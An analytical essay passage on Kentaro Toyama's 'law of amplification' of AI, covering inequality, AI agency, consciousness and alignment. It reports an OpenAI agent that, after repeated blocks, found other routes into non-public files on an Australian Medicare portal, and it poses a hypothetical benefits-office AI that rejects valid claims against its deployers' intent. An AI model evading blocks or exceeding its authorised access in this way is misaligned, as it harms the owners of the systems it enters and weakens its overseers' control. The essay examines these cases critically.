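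Redistribution works whatever the multipliers turn out to be, and it doesn't require slowing the technology down. If the capacities of 15 and 300 in the table were incomes, a 40 percent tax on the richer person, paid to the poorer one, would leave them with 135 and 180. But a basic income helps less against concentrated power. It can replace a wage, but not the bargaining strength that comes from doing work somebody needs, and a later government could cut it.

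He calls the present American tax system very regressive and cites Warren Buffett, who has said that he pays a lower tax rate than his assistant. The example shows that the system can favour a billionaire over a salaried employee, but it is far from showing that the system is regressive throughout. His more useful example is the top American income tax rate, which exceeded 90 percent at one point between about 1945 and 1970. That rate applied only to income above a high threshold, but it shows that a democracy can tax the rich far more heavily than the United States does today.

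Toyama thinks such changes usually follow a crisis. He says the extreme inequality of the 1920s helped cause both world war and the reforms that later made incomes more equal. He guesses that AI will push societies towards another crisis, although he thinks they could avoid the worst of it by acting thoughtfully. The precedent may not apply to AI. Governments at war needed millions of ordinary people as soldiers and factory workers, so they had reason to keep their support. A country that relied on AI for much of its work would need them less.

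He places his hopes in professionals. The Luddites, nineteenth-century English workers who protested against industrial machinery, failed partly because they were poorly organised and politically marginal, and the army suppressed them. In the 2017 essay, he argued that white-collar workers would organise well, win public sympathy and see that the economic system was at fault. He added in a December 2017 interview with Michigan Radio that politicians have relatives in these professions. Althoff and Reichardt's model gives him some support by predicting that the value of verbal skills will fall most and that wages at the very top will barely rise.

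One of the podcast's hosts, Simon Brown, objected that politicians have little incentive to raise taxes on the rich. Toyama replied that the rich may come to want reform. He had been in rooms with successful entrepreneurs who worried about "pitchforks", and he thought this fear gave them a reason to make billions of people less unhappy. But he also said that wealthy people were buying islands and building bunkers, which suggests that some of them would rather hide from unrest than pay higher taxes.

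Another host argued that companies will need customers who can afford their products, and Toyama agreed. Companies as a group therefore have a reason to support redistribution, but no single company does, because each keeps all the savings from cutting its own staff while the lost sales are spread across the economy.

The hardest problem for Toyama follows from his own complaint, in a 2017 essay, that the economic system "fails to separate wealth and state". If AI makes its owners much richer, they will have more money to spend on blocking the taxes he wants. Professionals owe much of their influence to their salaries and positions, and they would lose both in the crisis that is supposed to make them revolt. They are best placed to win reform while they still have their jobs, but by his account that is when they have the least reason to demand it.

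## When AI may be more than an amplifier

Toyama's predictions about jobs and ownership treat AI as a tool that somebody controls. On The Curious Advantage, host Simon Brown asked whether the law of amplification gave hope that AI agents would not replace people. Toyama answered that the law would probably hold for a while, but "AI might be different".

Toyama explained that the law assumes only human beings have agency, the power to pursue their own aims and make their own decisions. It also assumes that human beings treat only one another as having agency. He said that as AI grows more sophisticated, people might start acting as if it had agency, or give it a lot of decision-making power, and that some of what happens then "will not just be amplification".

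That answer covers only the failure of the second assumption. The first would fail if an AI system pursued aims that nobody had given it. Suppose a benefits office tells its AI system to be generous when handling claims, but the system learned in training to favor closing cases quickly. It then turns down complicated claims, against the office's intentions.

The second assumption can fail even if the system has no aims. The officials stop reading claims and accept the system's output, as they might trust an experienced colleague's judgment. That output then counts as a decision, even though the system may be turning people down because of some quirk in its data.

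A defender of Toyama's law could reply that the officials chose to stop reading, so the system is amplifying their laziness. That explains why nobody checks the decisions, but not which claims fail. If a generous office and a stingy one use the same system and it rejects the same people in both, the offices' intentions don't affect who gets the money.

Toyama expects the change to be gradual rather than "black or white". An office might first have AI summarise claims, then let it settle the easy ones, and later let it decide everything except appeals. At each step the result depends less on what the officials want. Until that process is well advanced, he expects AI to be mostly a powerful amplifier.

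### How close he thinks the technology is

In Susarla and colleagues' January 2024 panel of predictions, Toyama said the Achilles' heel of deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, was "generalized hard reasoning", such as deductive logic. He did not know whether quick tweaks would fix this weakness or whether AI needed a fundamentally different approach, as the neuroscientist Gary Marcus had suggested. He was wary of longer-term forecasts because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted in 1970 that a machine would match the average person within three to eight years.

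By the 2025 podcast, Toyama thought AI would need only tweaks to reach human logic. He said chatbots produced text that was statistically like human text but did not reason step by step the way people learn to in mathematics classes. He guessed that somebody would soon fix this. Evolution took billions of years to reach something like current AI and at most a couple of million more to reach human logic, so he thought the remaining step was small.

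This is a weak argument, since the time evolution took is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find the same thing. Computers could do long division decades before they could recognise a cat. But the prediction has held up well. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, reaching the gold-medal standard. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

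That is the kind of reasoning Toyama had found missing, although every contest problem has a neat solution, unlike many problems outside mathematics. The models were also still amplifying human intentions, because people chose the problems and set the models to work on them. Better reasoning does not give a system its own aims, but it gives people more reason to trust the system with decisions, which makes the second kind of failure more likely.

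Toyama expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of intellectual work. He said that people would then have to contend, for the first time in the history of civilisation, with something as smart as they are. He thought this would raise new kinds of ethical question, but was reluctant to put it strongly because he is not a philosopher.

Brown also asked him about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which companies and countries race to build superhuman AI. Brown worried that nobody has an incentive to slow down if the winner becomes all-powerful, and asked whether society had to wait for a crisis and hope that it was not too bad. As with inequality, Toyama thought a crisis was likely but avoidable. He then talked about rules to protect consumers and employees.

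Such rules suit the harms he usually discusses, in which a company uses AI as it intends and other people suffer. They would do much less about an AI system that had stopped following its owner's instructions, a possibility his answer did not address. In Hindi's 2026 profile, he mentioned "rogue AI-type scenarios" only in passing. Hindi closes by paraphrasing his view that AI's effect on humanity depends less on what machines become than on people's moral choices. That is a fair summary of the law of amplification, but it leaves out his exception, under which what machines become matters a great deal.

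### Agency without consciousness

On the podcast, Toyama described consciousness as whatever feels pain or knows the taste of coffee. He is "fairly convinced" that digital AI will never have it. He thinks that fish and insects are a little conscious, but that the most powerful supercomputer running the latest AI is no more conscious than his pocket calculator.

AI does not need to be conscious to break the law of amplification. A system only needs to choose actions that serve some goal, and keep doing so when circumstances change, in ways that the people who deployed it did not decide. A chess program picks winning moves, presumably without feeling anything about winning. If the system in the benefits office turns down a valid claim, the family loses the same money whether or not the system is conscious. Consciousness does matter to whether people could wrong an AI system by mistreating it.

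Toyama's confidence is hard to reconcile with other things he said in the same answer. He said that science cannot prove that anything is conscious, that researchers are extremely far from understanding consciousness, and that he could not even prove that his hosts were conscious. He assumes they are because they resemble him. But a fish does not resemble him much, and he gave no reason why being digital should rule out consciousness.

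On the podcast Where Shall We Meet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach discussed the opposing view, that consciousness does not depend on the material a mind is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers argues for this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. The person goes on talking and behaving as before. If the chips cannot support consciousness, it must either vanish when one particular cell is replaced or fade gradually while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed, and Chalmers finds both implausible.

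Someone who shares Toyama's view could accept one of those outcomes. The argument also covers only a copy of a brain in which a chip replaces each cell, and a chatbot is not such a copy. So Toyama may well be right about today's systems, but "never" is too strong.

He worries more about what people will believe. Millions already have a digital boyfriend or girlfriend, he said, and companies offer avatars of the dead that relatives can keep talking to, which did not seem healthy to him. Brown, despite knowing it was a simulation, had been moved by a recording in which two AI-generated presenters discover that they are not real, and one phones home to find that his wife does not exist.

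Toyama thinks that once people treat machines as conscious, many of the problems arise whether or not the belief is true. One is that his second assumption fails. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may give weight to its apparent wishes or hesitate to switch it off, and its output then changes people's behavior in a way nobody intended.

### The Medicare portal

In his 2024 predictions, Toyama also expected AI assistants to start holding conversations on people's behalf "but behind your back", and some of these conversations to go haywire. On The Curious Advantage the following year, the host Garrick Jones repeated the philosopher Andy Clark's remark that AI could so far act in the world only through people. Less than a year later, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website.

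Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, outlined the incident at a press conference in New York in September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said that on 18 June, OpenAI researchers had set an internal model to research public spending on medicines. After being blocked repeatedly, the model tried other routes and got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Investigators had found no sign that it reached anyone's personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the files were "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

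Much of this looks like amplification of OpenAI's priorities, including a habit of acting first and checking later. The company wanted information, and Albanese assumed that its reasons were commercial. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. A company that put caution first would probably have monitored the agent while it worked and reported the breach sooner.

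The reading has the usual weakness of inferring the company's priorities from what went wrong. It also leaves out the most important fact about the case, that apparently nobody wanted the break-in. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", and Marles said of the agent, "It wasn't asked to." If a technology multiplies a wish to know what governments spend on medicines, the result should be a great deal of information about spending, not a break-in.

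One could still call this negligence by OpenAI, like that of a haulage firm whose lorry hits a wall because the firm neglected its brakes. That negligence explains why nothing stopped the agent, but not why the agent needed stopping. Unlike the lorry, the agent looked for another route when it found one blocked, so explaining its behaviour also requires looking at how it chose what to do next.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity". Fortune (2026) explains misalignment as behaviour that a model's user did not intend, and describes a worse form in which the model pretends to pursue its goal while really pursuing a different one. Nothing published about the Medicare case points to the worse form. The agent seems to have been pursuing its task by means that nobody had approved.

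The case is therefore closer to the failure Toyama described, in which people hand over decisions. OpenAI had let the agent decide what to do when a website refused a request, and may never have thought of this as a decision. Staff could not have made every such choice across billions of runs, so a company can give up a good deal of control without deciding to.

Lawyers face much the same difficulty as Toyama's law, because many serious crimes require somebody to have intended the act. In late September the Australian government had still not determined who was legally responsible for the Medicare hack, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A government review later suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would apply to a company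 that had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm from its model's conduct. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Toyama's case for regulation can therefore hold even where amplification does not explain the harm.

### Amplification and alignment

All this leads to two conclusions about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Toyama does not draw them himself.

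The law of amplification assumes that AI does what its deployer wants. In Toyama's 2011 statement, technology multiplies people's capacity in the direction of their intention. Unlike a shovel, an AI agent may depart from that intention, so someone has to make sure it doesn't.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team with a capacity of 4 uses an agent that multiplies it by 3, but the agent works at an angle of 30 degrees to what the team intends. The team gets 12 × cos 30°, or about 10.4 units, of what it wanted and 12 × sin 30°, or 6 units, of something nobody chose. If a more capable agent multiplies the team's capacity by 30 at the same angle, the team gets about 104 units of what it wanted and 60 of what nobody chose. The unwanted part has grown tenfold although the agent is no worse aligned than before, and the team may be delighted because the part it wanted has grown tenfold too.

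The second conclusion is that reducing the angle to zero would make the law hold in full, for bad intentions as well as good ones. An agent that reliably did what its deployer wanted would not have broken into the Medicare portal for researchers who only wanted spending figures, but it would have done so for a criminal who asked. If its maker had trained it to refuse, the result would depend on the maker's intentions instead.
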